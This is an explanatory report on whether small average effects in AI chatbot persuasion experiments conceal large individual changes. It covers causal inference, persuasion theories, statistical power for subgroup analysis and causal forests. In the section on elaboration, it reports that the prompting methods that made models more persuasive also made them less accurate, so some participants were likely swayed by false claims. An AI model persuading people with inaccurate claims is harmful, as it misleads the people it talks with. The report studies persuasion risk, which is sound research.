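# Do small average effects hide large ones? Differences between people in AI persuasion experiments

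## How a small average effect can conceal large individual changes

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, want or do. Researchers study it mainly through randomised experiments in which participants talk with a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce language). The researchers record participants' opinions before and after the conversation, and usually report the average change as the main result. A small average change reliably indicates that the danger is small only if participants reacted in roughly the same way, and researchers cannot tell from the average alone whether they did.

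### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, and their procedure is typical of the field. They recruited English-fluent adults through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Each recruit had to pass a short writing test, read a consent form explaining that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model, and give basic demographic details. Each participant then received one political issue at random and completed a pretest, a first measurement in which they answered three questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their answer in a text box.

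The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to talk with a language model instructed to argue for a fixed position on the issue, and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again. The chatbot's effect is the mean of these second answers in the persuasion group minus the mean in the control group.

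The control group accounts for changes in people's answers that are unrelated to the chatbot. For example, people may think about the question a little longer or read it differently the second time. Because people are assigned to groups at random, this drift should be about the same in both, and the subtraction removes it. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for the pretest answers, which makes the estimate more precise because two people who start at 20 and 80 will usually still be far apart at the end.

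Other teams use variations of the same design. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to a chatbot that advocated for one of the top two candidates in a national election. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), one outcome was whether participants signed a petition, and those who had talked with the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. For a yes-or-no outcome like this, a percentage point means one person in a hundred, while on an attitude scale it means one point out of 100.

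### One person, two possible outcomes

Suppose a participant starts at 40 and finishes at 55 after talking with the persuasive chatbot. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference between 55 and where she would have finished in the control group. If she would have finished at 48, the effect is 7 points rather than the full 15. The effect could also be 15 points or zero, and we can't know because she was never in the control group.

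Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, expressed this idea in a simplified version of a model developed by the statistician Donald Rubin in the 1970s. For a person *u*, let Yₜ(u) be the outcome with the treatment and Y꜀(u) the outcome with the control. The individual effect is the difference:

Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Putting the same person through both conversations in turn helps only under the strong assumptions that her answers do not drift over time and that the first conversation does not affect her response to the second. Holland gives a light switch as an example where such assumptions are plausible. They are much less plausible for attitudes, because a persuasive conversation is meant to change them.

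The way round the problem is to give up on the individual and estimate a mean. The average of the individual effects equals the average outcome under treatment minus the average outcome under control:

E(Yₜ − Y꜀) = E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀)

The two terms on the right can come from different people, and random assignment makes the two groups comparable. This quantity is the average treatment effect. It tells the researcher the mean of the individual effects but not what each person's effect was.

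A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share a measured trait, such as little knowledge of the issue. Statisticians call it the conditional average treatment effect. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field's main frameworks, writes it as E{Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x}, where X is the trait. A moderator is a trait, measured before treatment, that predicts the size of the effect. Heterogeneity is real variation in effects between people, and the tail is the small share of people with the largest effects.

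### Four worlds with the same average

Lin and colleagues found that the average effect on support for US presidential candidates was roughly 3 points on a 100-point scale. Many different combinations of individual changes would produce an average of that size.

| World | What happens to every 100 people | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves a little | 100 move 3 points toward the chatbot's position | 3 points |
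| A few move very far | 5 move 60 points toward it; 95 do not move | 3 points |
| People move both ways | 50 move 12 points toward it; 50 move 6 points away | 3 points |
| A larger tail, with some backlash | 10 move 60 points toward it; 60 move 5 points away; 30 do not move | 3 points |

In *Causal quartets*, Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) drew a similar set of pictures, showing how the same average can come from a constant effect, mild variation, wide variation in both directions, or "occasional large effects". They stress that no one can directly observe the effects they drew, and they think this is partly why researchers slip into assuming a constant effect.

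The average partly limits the tail. If nobody moves away from the chatbot's position, at most 5 people in 100 can move toward it by 60 points or more, because five moves of 60 points already add up to the total of 300. The last row of the table shows how much this limit depends on the absence of backlash. The scale also limits the tail, because only someone who would otherwise have answered 40 or lower can rise by 60 points. The big movers in the second world must therefore be people who would otherwise have been cool or hostile to the position. The worlds would also tend to differ in how widely the final answers spread, and statistical tests for a tail start from that difference.

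When the outcome is yes or no, an average effect between 0 and 100 percentage points cannot be the same for everyone. Gelman and colleagues discuss a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points, from 30% to 55%. Each patient either lives or dies, so the drug cannot give every patient a 25-point benefit. One possibility is that, of 1,000 patients, 300 would live either way, 450 would die either way and the drug would save 250, which is "a 100% benefit for 25% of the patients". Another is that it would save 350 and kill 100. Similarly, the petition result's average effect of 12.8 points means that at least about 13 people in 100 signed who otherwise would not have. They did not necessarily change their minds much, since a slight nudge is enough for someone who was already close to signing.

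### Three claims about what the average hides

Doubts about averages tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that measured groups differ is the easiest to test. Suppose that 20 of every 100 participants report high trust in AI, and that all five of the big movers in the second world are among them. The average effect is then 15 points in the high-trust group and zero among everyone else. With enough participants, comparing the two groups' average effects would detect this difference. But nobody in the high-trust group moved 15 points, since five people moved 60 and fifteen did not move.

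A separate claim is that some people move a long way but no one can predict who they will be. If the same five people were spread evenly, with one among the 20 with high trust and four among the other 80, both groups would show an average of exactly 3 points. Comparing the groups would then show no difference, even though five people still moved a long way. A null result for trust in AI, age or education is therefore evidence about that moderator, but only weak evidence about whether some people move a long way.

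Another claim is that the people who come to harm were never in the study. Someone who does not use Prolific, or who fails the writing test, affects neither the mean nor the spread, and reanalysing the data cannot show how that person would have responded. Gelman and colleagues point out that the average effect "depends on who is being averaged over". Their example is the opposite of the usual worry. Designers of medical trials often recruit the patients they expect to respond most, so the average effect is higher in the trial than it would be in the wider population. Whether the people missing from persuasion studies are more or less persuadable than the participants is an empirical question.

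### Differences between issues and models

Persuasion studies report a lot of variation, but most of it is not between people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved participants by an average of 11.76 points and an August 2024 version by 8.62. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups were alike. The gap is a difference between two averages, and we can't tell from it how much individuals varied around either one.

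Two other figures from the same work are easy to misread. The number of checkable factual claims a model made explained 44% of the variability in persuasive effects between experimental conditions, but this figure does not show how much participants differed from one another. The researchers also found an effect of 15.9 points in the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instructions and training they predicted to be most persuasive. This is again an average, and the 500 participants were selected by the treatment they received, not by how persuadable they were.

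The choice of issues creates the same difficulty. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 policy positions from Hackenburg and colleagues' pool, four from each of 15 policy areas, and selected them because they had previously produced large persuasion effects. Choosing such issues raises the average effect without making anyone more susceptible to persuasion.

How much a person's views change can depend on the issue. A participant who moves 40 points on housing policy might not move at all on defence. When each person has one conversation on one issue, a large individual effect could come from a persuadable person or from an unusually good match between person and argument. Researchers would need repeated conversations with the same people to begin to separate these explanations, which matters if the aim is to identify people who are at risk in general.

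### What "vulnerable" can mean

The word "vulnerable" can mean at least three things. A vulnerable person may be easier to persuade than others, which in this report means having larger individual effects. They may also be harmed more by being persuaded. Someone deep in debt, for example, may be no more persuadable than a wealthy neighbour but still suffer far more from the same bad investment. Or they may belong to a group that the law protects. Persuasion experiments with attitude scales measure only the first of these.

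The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of the legal sense. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The amending act of July 2026 did not roll back anything already in force, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

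The Act does not define "vulnerabilities". The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) draw on both of the other senses. They describe the protected groups as less able to recognise or resist manipulation, and note that a harm that is minor for most people may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities. Loneliness falls outside Article 5(1)(b) because anyone may experience it, so isolated people, who often come up in discussions of chatbots, are not a protected group under this provision merely because they are isolated. Exploiting loneliness may still breach the separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques in Article 5(1)(a).

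Galli and Novelli object that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait or state of certain individuals and groups. They argue that it is present in all interaction between humans and AI, and that its degree depends on how the system is designed and used. If they are right, the people whose views change most in a persuasion experiment may not be a fixed type, and researchers who look for moderators only among demographic traits could miss many of them.

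### Why elections turn on averages and fraud on tails

How much these individual changes matter depends on the outcome. In an election, the average effect on votes is nearly all that a campaign or an election analyst needs to know, because votes are added up. If a chatbot wins a candidate five votes in every hundred and loses two, the count changes by three, the same as if it had won three and lost none. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice and point out that shifts of this size can matter a great deal in close races.

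One exception is that votes count for more in a marginal district than in a safe one. Another is that an average on an attitude scale is an imperfect guide to votes, because a 3-point shift changes someone's vote only if they were nearly undecided, while a 60-point shift will often change it. Researchers can mostly solve this second problem by measuring vote choice directly, without having to identify the tail of large shifts.

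Fraud and personal harm do not add up in this way. Someone who becomes 3 points more willing to trust an investment offer will probably keep her savings, but someone who becomes 60 points more willing may lose them. If the same chatbot makes another user more suspicious, the person who lost her savings does not get them back. The Commission's guidelines reflect this in their assessment of harm under Article 5(1)(a), where the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. Under the guidelines, authorities should first consider the "average" individual in a targeted group, meaning a typical person rather than a statistical mean. If this approach fails, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised, they may look at specific individuals instead.

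A harmful tail can also be far smaller than the one in the worked example. If one person in a thousand moves by 60 points and nobody else moves, the average effect is 0.06 points. An experiment that gave 2,000 people the persuasive conversation would include about two such people, while a service with a million similar users would have about a thousand.

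## What persuasion theory and earlier experiments predict about who changes their mind

Psychologists and political scientists studied who is easiest to persuade long before chatbots existed. Their theories are useful because researchers have to decide before an experiment begins which traits to measure, and each theory suggests different ones. The theories partly disagree about people who know little about an issue, and none of the main ones directly predicts how easily isolated people are persuaded.

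### Receiving a message and accepting it

The psychologist William McGuire argued in 1968 that persuasion has two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means attending to it and understanding it, and must then yield to it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, used the same two steps to explain changes in political opinion. His 1992 book turned them into the receive-accept-sample model, which Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, call the most influential theory of how people form opinions. (The "sample" step concerns how people put together an answer when an interviewer asks for one.)

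In this model, political knowledge pulls in two directions. People who follow politics closely are more likely to come across a message and understand it, but they are also better at resisting it. According to the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to see the conflict. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore a product:

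P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept once received)

The figures below are only illustrative, and they describe a message that goes against the person's leanings.

| Knowledge | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of change | Chance of change if everyone receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

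When a message doesn't fit people's leanings, moderately informed people change their minds most. The least informed would be easy to persuade, but the message reaches only three in ten of them. Nearly all of the best informed receive it, but most reject it. If the message fits their leanings, well-informed people are the most likely to accept it.

The evidence is better for the reception step than for the acceptance step. Dobrzynska and Blais used interviews with 3,609 voters from the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought mainly over free trade with the United States. In the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% in the least aware third. But among voters who knew the parties' positions, greater awareness did not strengthen the link between their general leanings and their opinion on free trade.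 Those who leaned against the agreement turned against it during the campaign, by similar amounts among the most and least aware.

Dobrzynska and Blais accept that one election cannot refute the model. They also complain that its predictions depend on a message's intensity and familiarity, terms vague enough for a defender to explain away a contrary result. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, argued that the core of the model "still works well" if researchers apply it properly.

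### If everyone receives the message

Assigning people to a conversation removes most of the reception step. Participants in the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could have stopped after two turns and kept their fixed fee, but on average they continued for much longer. If the chance of reception is 1 for everyone, the chance of change equals the chance of acceptance, as in the last column of the table. The least informed people are then the most likely to change, and the best informed are the least likely.

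This step is an inference from the model. Neither McGuire nor Zaller was writing about chatbots, and the result depends on the acceptance figures staying the same in a conversation, which they might not. In Zaller's account, well-informed people resist because they pick up cues about whose side an argument serves. A chatbot that argues without a party label gives few such cues, so well-informed people might resist it less than they resist a politician, which would shrink the gap between the groups.

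Reception also includes understanding, and someone who knows little about an issue may not follow every argument. With these figures, the low-knowledge group would be persuaded less often than the middle group if its chance of receiving the message dropped below about 0.83. Under the model, even the least informed people can connect a message to their values if it is both intense and familiar, so knowledge should make the most difference on obscure issues.

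Ordinary news and campaigns are a poor guide to what happens in an assigned conversation, because people differ so much in what they see. *Exposure to Information, Belief Integration, and Individual Responsiveness to Agenda Change* (1984) found that people with more education and more interest in politics responded more to changes in the media's political agenda between 1964 and 1980. The people who paid the least attention could still have been the easiest to persuade if they had been listening.

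### How sure people are of what they believe

Bayesian accounts treat a message as evidence, which people combine with what they already believed, known as their prior. Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, describes the version that political scientists have argued over. In it, the new belief is an average of the prior and the evidence, and whichever is more precise counts for more. For a person who starts at position P and hears evidence that points to position E:

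change = (E − P) × evidence weight ÷ (evidence weight + prior weight)

Suppose two people start at 40 on a 100-point scale and hear a case that points to 80. One gives her own view and the evidence equal weight, so she moves 20 points. The other gives his own view nine times the weight of the evidence, so he moves 4 points. Under this formula, people who are less certain should move further. People who know little about an issue are often unsure about it, but some are certain anyway. The starting point also matters, since the first person would have moved 35 points if she had started at 10.

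People who distrust a source think it would probably make the same claim even if the claim were false, so hearing it barely changes their belief. Coppock imagines climate sceptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1%. They think scientists would report warming with a probability of 0.99 if climate change were real and 0.98 if it were not, so a report of warming raises their belief only to 1.01%.

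The same arithmetic shows how much trust could matter with a chatbot. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and that the chatbot would be 99% likely to argue for it if it were true. If she thinks the chatbot would be 98% likely to argue for it even if it were false, the chatbot's argument raises her estimate only to 50.3%. If she thinks that likelihood is 20%, the argument raises her estimate to 83%.

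Coppock mainly objects that the Bayesian account can fit any result. People can hold any view about how likely the evidence would be if a claim were false, so an effect of any size, in either direction, is consistent with Bayes' rule. The testable predictions come from the weighted-average version, not from Bayes' rule itself.

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) note that people who reason towards a conclusion they like often produce the same data as people who weigh the evidence fairly. They try to separate the two by changing the order in which participants see information, because order should not affect a Bayesian's final belief.

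### Careful thought and shortcuts

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. People who are motivated and able to do this respond mainly to the quality of the arguments. Others rely more on cues, such as whether the source seems expert or the text reads fluently. Motivation depends partly on a trait called need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire.

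Chaiken (1980) proposed a similar distinction between systematic processing and the use of simple rules, such as the rule that experts are usually right. This complicates the idea that people must understand a message before they can accept it, since someone who cannot follow a chatbot's argument may still accept its conclusion because the chatbot sounds knowledgeable.

In the model, whether people with a high or low need for cognition are easier to persuade depends on the message. People with a high need for cognition think harder about arguments, so they should move further when the arguments are strong. People with a low need for cognition rely more on cues, so they should move further when the arguments are weak but well presented. An average over both kinds of message could show no difference between the groups.

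Chatbots make this hard to test, because the same text can work in both ways. A long series of facts may be a strong argument to one participant and merely a sign of expertise to another. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the persuasion strategy they gave the models. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect by 2.29 points compared with simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so some of the participants were probably swayed by false claims.

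### Predictions for three groups

The table applies each theory to an assigned conversation with a chatbot. The entries on trust in AI are extrapolations, since all three theories are older than chatbots.

| Theory | Little knowledge of the issue | High trust in AI | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception and acceptance | Larger effects, mainly when the message goes against the person's leanings and the issue is unfamiliar | Larger effects, if people treat the AI as they treat a trusted political figure | No prediction |
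| Bayesian, weighted average | Larger effects among those who are also unsure | Larger effects among those who think the AI would rarely argue for something false | No direct prediction |
| Elaboration likelihood | More influence from cues and less from the quality of arguments; the total effect could be larger or smaller | Larger effects, mainly among people who do not think hard about the arguments | No direct prediction |

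Finding no difference in persuasion between more and less knowledgeable people would count most clearly against the reception and acceptance model, as long as the study looked separately at people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start. It would be weaker evidence against the Bayesian account unless the researchers had also asked people how certain they were. Comparing average effects between people with high and low need for cognition tests the elaboration likelihood model very little unless the researchers also vary the quality of the arguments.

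The theories support only indirect guesses about isolation. An isolated person may have fewer friends or relatives to argue against what a chatbot tells them. In Bayesian terms, they would receive less competing evidence afterwards, so the effect might last longer without being larger at first. They might also spend more time talking to chatbots, but experiments that give everyone one conversation remove that difference. If these guesses are right, isolation could matter a great deal over several weeks but hardly at all in the standard experiment.

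### Experiments before chatbots

Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested whether people are easier to persuade when they know less. They ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 US presidential election. Some participants saw messages for or against Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and a control group saw none. Voters at the time knew less about Biden than about Trump. Kalla told Grossmann (2022), in the interview *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, that messages about Biden moved the vote margin by about 4 points and messages about Trump by about 1.5. Pro-Biden messages also persuaded some Republicans, and the effect was fairly similar for strong and weak Republicans.

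This result fits the Bayesian account, but it compares two candidates rather than groups of voters, so it does not show that the least informed voters moved most. Biden and Trump also differed in many ways besides how well voters knew them. Kalla also warned against reading the figures as real-world effects, because participants answered immediately after seeing the messages.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, estimated the average persuasive effect of campaign contact at zero from 49 field experiments. One of the rare exceptions came when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and campaigns invested unusually heavily in identifying persuadable voters.

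Coppock argues that persuasive information moves nearly everyone in the same direction and by about the same amount, typically around 5 percentage points. The published version of his book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), concludes that people almost never move away from the position a message supports. The book draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to his profile page at the research network EGAP.

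In one of Coppock's experiments, participants read a 1,000-word newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax. One sample was about 1,000 people recruited through an online labour market, and the other was policy professionals such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. In both samples, Democrats and Republicans moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale.

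This fits poorly with the prediction that well-informed people change their views least when everyone receives the message. Nearly everyone assigned an article receives it, yet the professionals changed their views about as much as the online workers did. Coppock also reports similar effects for people with more and less education. But occupation and education are only rough proxies for knowledge of tax policy, and similar group averages cannot show whether people within each group changed their views by similar amounts.

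The setting may matter too. Kim's *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* found that partisans accepted evidence against their own side when nothing in the experiment stirred up their feelings, but were less receptive when the context was hostile.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) is the largest of these tests of whether a small average hides large differences. The researchers tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a new sample to watch campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage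 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Democrats moved 0.035 scale points further than Republicans, and independents moved 0.023 further. Both differences were within the margin of error. Coppock and colleagues also estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.15 scale points across combinations of advertisement, party and type of state. A combination two standard deviations above the average would therefore move people by about 0.35 scale points, or 9 points out of 100, which is modest but seven times the average.

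The four statistical tests for variation pointed to more variation in effects than the article's conclusion did. One found clear evidence that effects varied (P = 0.0002). The article reported P values of 0.07, 0.09 and 0.96 for the other three. A value of 0.96 would suggest very little variation, but a later list of *Errata* corrects it to 0.0961, so all three were only a little above the usual threshold of 0.05.

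Party was the only personal trait the researchers compared. They ran many short surveys instead of fewer long ones, so they did not measure need for cognition or interest in politics. On average, 42% of the people who started a survey did not finish it, and the researchers had to rely on weighting to correct for this.

The small average effect also made differences between people hard to detect. If half the population were twice as persuadable as the other half, an average effect of 0.049 scale points would mean that the two halves moved by 0.033 and 0.065 points. The gap between them would be slightly smaller than the standard error (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty) in the comparison of Democrats with Republicans, so a comparison of that precision would probably miss it. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points on average, the same ratio would mean shifts of 6.7 and 13.3 points.

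## How many participants it takes to compare subgroups

The chance of finding a gap like the one between 6.7 and 13.3 points depends on the number of participants, the size of the more persuadable group, and how much people's answers vary for unrelated reasons. A short formula combines these three factors.

### The smallest difference a study can detect

Suppose N people take part, half of them talk with the persuasive chatbot, and a share p of them have the trait of interest. Let s be the standard deviation of the outcome after using the pretest, meaning how widely final answers scatter around what people's first answers would predict. The subgroup has Np members, with Np/2 in each arm of the experiment. The variance of an average is s² divided by the number of people, and the variances of two independent averages add up when one is subtracted from the other. The variance of the subgroup's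 estimated effect is therefore:

s²/(Np/2) + s²/(Np/2) = 4s²/(Np)

The same reasoning gives 4s²/(N(1 − p)) for everyone else. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference between the subgroup's effect and everyone else's:

SE = 2s ÷ √(N p(1 − p))

A study has 80% power if it would detect a true difference in 80% of repetitions. This requires the true difference to be 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant, and the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of estimates to reach significance.

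The standard errors in the supplement to *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* imply that s was about 10.5 points in the US experiment and 18 in the Canadian one, compared with the 12.5 assumed in the table. In the US experiment, a model that relied mainly on the pretest explained 94% of the variation in final support for the candidates. Without that model, s would have been about 42.

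| Subgroup's share of participants | 2,000 participants | 10,000 participants | 77,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 points | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 3.9 points | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 7.2 points | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.5% | 22 points | 9.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.1% | 50 points | 22 points | 8.0 points |

With 2,000 participants, a 0.5% subgroup is ten people and a 0.1% subgroup is two, so those figures are rough. If answers varied as much as they did in Canada, every figure would be 44% higher.

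These are differences in average effects, and the people who share a trait are rarely exactly the people who move. Suppose one person in a thousand moves 60 points and nobody else moves. If researchers could identify those people in advance, 77,000 participants would be more than enough, since 60 is far above 8. But suppose researchers can only identify the most isolated 5% of people, and everyone who moves is in that group. Then one in 50 of the group moves, the group's average effect is 1.2 points, and 77,000 participants are only just enough.

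### Many chatbots and few controls

The formula assumes the two arms are the same size. If a share q of participants talk with the persuasive chatbot, the standard error becomes s ÷ √(N p(1 − p) q(1 − q)), which is smallest when q is one half. With 10% of participants in the control group, the smallest detectable difference is 1.67 times as large as in the table.

The last column matches the combined size of the three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but it assumes a more favourable design than theirs. Participants in their first study could have two conversations, so there were at most about 106,500 measured outcomes. More than 91,000 of these followed a persuasive conversation, which leaves at most 15% for the control group. That imbalance alone would raise the figures by at least 40%, although the second conversations offset part of the increase.

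Spreading participants over several models loses little precision if researchers only want to know whether a subgroup responds more to these chatbots on average, but it loses a lot if they want to know whether a subgroup is especially susceptible to one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues used 19 models and eight prompting strategies. If their conversations had been evenly spread, each combination of model and strategy would have had about 600, including 30 with members of a 5% subgroup and three with members of a 0.5% subgroup. Their 500 most persuasive conversations are no better for this purpose, because even with an unlimited control group, 500 conversations could compare subgroups only as precisely as the 2,000-person experiment in the table.

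Smaller studies can divide their participants fewer times before the groups become too small to compare. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used two issues, four models and two prompts, for 16 versions of the conversation. If an experiment with this design had 2,000 people, half of them controls, each version would have about 60 people, and only about three of them would belong to a subgroup that makes up 5% of the sample.

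Splitting the sample by issue makes the subgroups even smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues' second and third studies spread 47,417 people over 697 policy positions, or about 68 people for each. The reception and acceptance model suggests that people who know little about politics are especially persuadable only on obscure issues. To detect this pattern, researchers would have to group the obscure issues together.

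### Why an interaction can take 16 times the sample

Statisticians call a difference between two groups' effects an interaction, and the average effect in the whole sample a main effect. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considered two groups of equal size and an interaction half the size of the main effect. For example, a chatbot might move one group by 12.5 points and the other by 7.5, making the main effect 10 and the interaction 5.

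When p is one half, the standard error is 2s/√N for the main effect and 4s/√N for the interaction. The interaction is also half as large as the main effect, so it is a quarter as many standard errors from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

The factor depends on how large the difference between groups is assumed to be. Gelman's 2023 post of the same title shows that it falls to 4 if one group moves three times as far as the other, and to 1 if one group doesn't move at all. For groups that move 13.3 and 6.7 points, it is 9. The factor rises quickly when one group is small. If the effect on a subgroup with 5% of participants exceeds the effect on everyone else by half the main effect, the factor is 84.

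Whether this matters in practice depends on how persuasive the chatbot is. With s at 12.5, about 50 people are enough to detect a main effect of 10 points, and about 800 to detect a 5-point gap between two halves of the sample. Many persuasion experiments are larger than that. But the US experiment by Lin and colleagues found a main effect of only about 3 points. Its s was 10.5, so detecting a 1.5-point gap between two halves of the sample would have taken about 6,100 people, and 2,306 took part.

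### False positives and exaggerated estimates

Researchers usually measure many traits, and testing more of them makes a false positive more likely. The Canadian experiment looked for moderators among 19 traits. If none of them mattered, testing each one separately at the usual 5% threshold would give a 62% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests were independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, it raises the smallest detectable difference from 7.2 to about 9.9 points for a 5% subgroup of 2,000 people.

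Another remedy is to register a few subgroups in advance, as medical journals and the US drug regulator require. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) found subgroup analyses in 76 of 189 trials published in leading economics journals. They object that analyzing only registered subgroups wastes much of the information in a large dataset.

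The statistics blog Data Colada suggests that many published interactions come from searching the data after the planned test has failed, for instance by splitting the sample at the median of the father's age. It also describes the common mistake of concluding that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose the effect is 8 points among people with high trust in AI and 4 points among the rest, each with a standard error of 3. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 4 points with a standard error of 4.2, which is not good evidence that trust matters.

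In small subgroups, an estimate also has to be exaggerated to be significant. In Gelman's example, a study with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for the interaction, and significant interaction estimates are on average more than three times too large. Similarly, in an experiment with 2,000 people, the standard error for a 0.5% subgroup is about 8 points, so an estimate has to exceed 15 points in either direction to be significant. If the subgroup's true extra effect is 5 points, the study will probably miss it, and any significant estimate will be at least three times too large or have the wrong sign.

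### When the trait is hard to measure

Loneliness is harder to measure than age. A short questionnaire will classify some lonely people as not lonely and vice versa, which mixes the groups and shrinks the difference between them.

Suppose that 5% of participants are lonely and that the chatbot moves them 10 points further than everyone else. A questionnaire flags 70% of the lonely people but also 5% of the others. Because most participants are not lonely, only 42% of the people it flags are. The gap between flagged and unflagged people is then about 4 points instead of 10. With 2,000 participants and a perfect measure of loneliness, researchers could detect a gap of 7.2 points or more, so they would probably find the true one. With this questionnaire, they could detect a gap of 5.7 points or more, so they would probably miss the 4-point gap.

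More participants would make the estimate of 4 more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to 10. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) simulated experiments in which the trait that determined the effect was measured with increasing error. When the measurement contained no information about the trait, a test based on a causal forest had almost no power at any sample size. Tests that compare the spread of outcomes in the two arms still worked, because they don't require measuring the trait.

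### How a causal forest works

Comparing traits one at a time would miss a group such as young people who trust AI and know little about politics. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that looks for such combinations. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2024) explains the method step by step.

The software first predicts each person's outcome from their traits, including the pretest, without using their treatment arm. It subtracts this prediction from the actual outcome, which removes differences unrelated to the treatment. It does the same for treatment status, subtracting each person's chance of being treated, which researchers already know in a randomised experiment.

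The software then draws a random part of the sample and grows a tree. It tries every possible cut on every trait, such as under or over 25 years old, estimates the treatment effect on each side, and chooses the cut that best separates people with large effects from people with small ones. It splits each side again in the same way until the groups are small or further splits no longer help. The "honest" version uses some people to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects, so that the chance variation that led the software to choose a split doesn't also exaggerate the estimated difference between the two sides.

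The software grows many trees this way, each on a different random part of the sample. To predict the effect for a particular person, it weights each participant by how often they end up in the same final group as that person, then estimates the effect in the weighted sample. This is still a subgroup effect, so people with identical measured traits get the same prediction.

The rule for choosing cuts also makes very small groups hard to find. According to grf-labs' *grf guide*, the documentation of a widely used causal forest package, the software chooses the cut with the highest score, which is the squared difference between the two sides' effects multiplied by the number of people on each side. A cut that separates 0.5% of the sample therefore needs a difference in effects about seven times as large to score the same as a cut that halves the sample.

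### Importance scores and partial dependence plots

Researchers often summarise a forest with importance scores, which count how often the trees split on each trait and give more weight to early splits. A high score means that the trait was useful for dividing this sample, but it doesn't give the direction or size of the difference, or show that the difference is real. In the forests that Lin and colleagues ran on Canadian and Polish voters, a trait counted as "important" if its score was above the average for all traits. Unless every score is identical, at least one trait will pass that test, even if all of them are irrelevant.

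Trees can also split on the wrong trait. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) compared several single-tree methods on data from a medical trial, running each 50 times with different random seeds. In 30 of the 50 runs on mortality, one method first split patients by whether their lymph nodes were affected, although a direct test found no sign that this trait changed the treatment's effect. A more conservative method reported no subgroups in 42 of 50 runs, so it missed the one trait that had some evidence of changing the effect.

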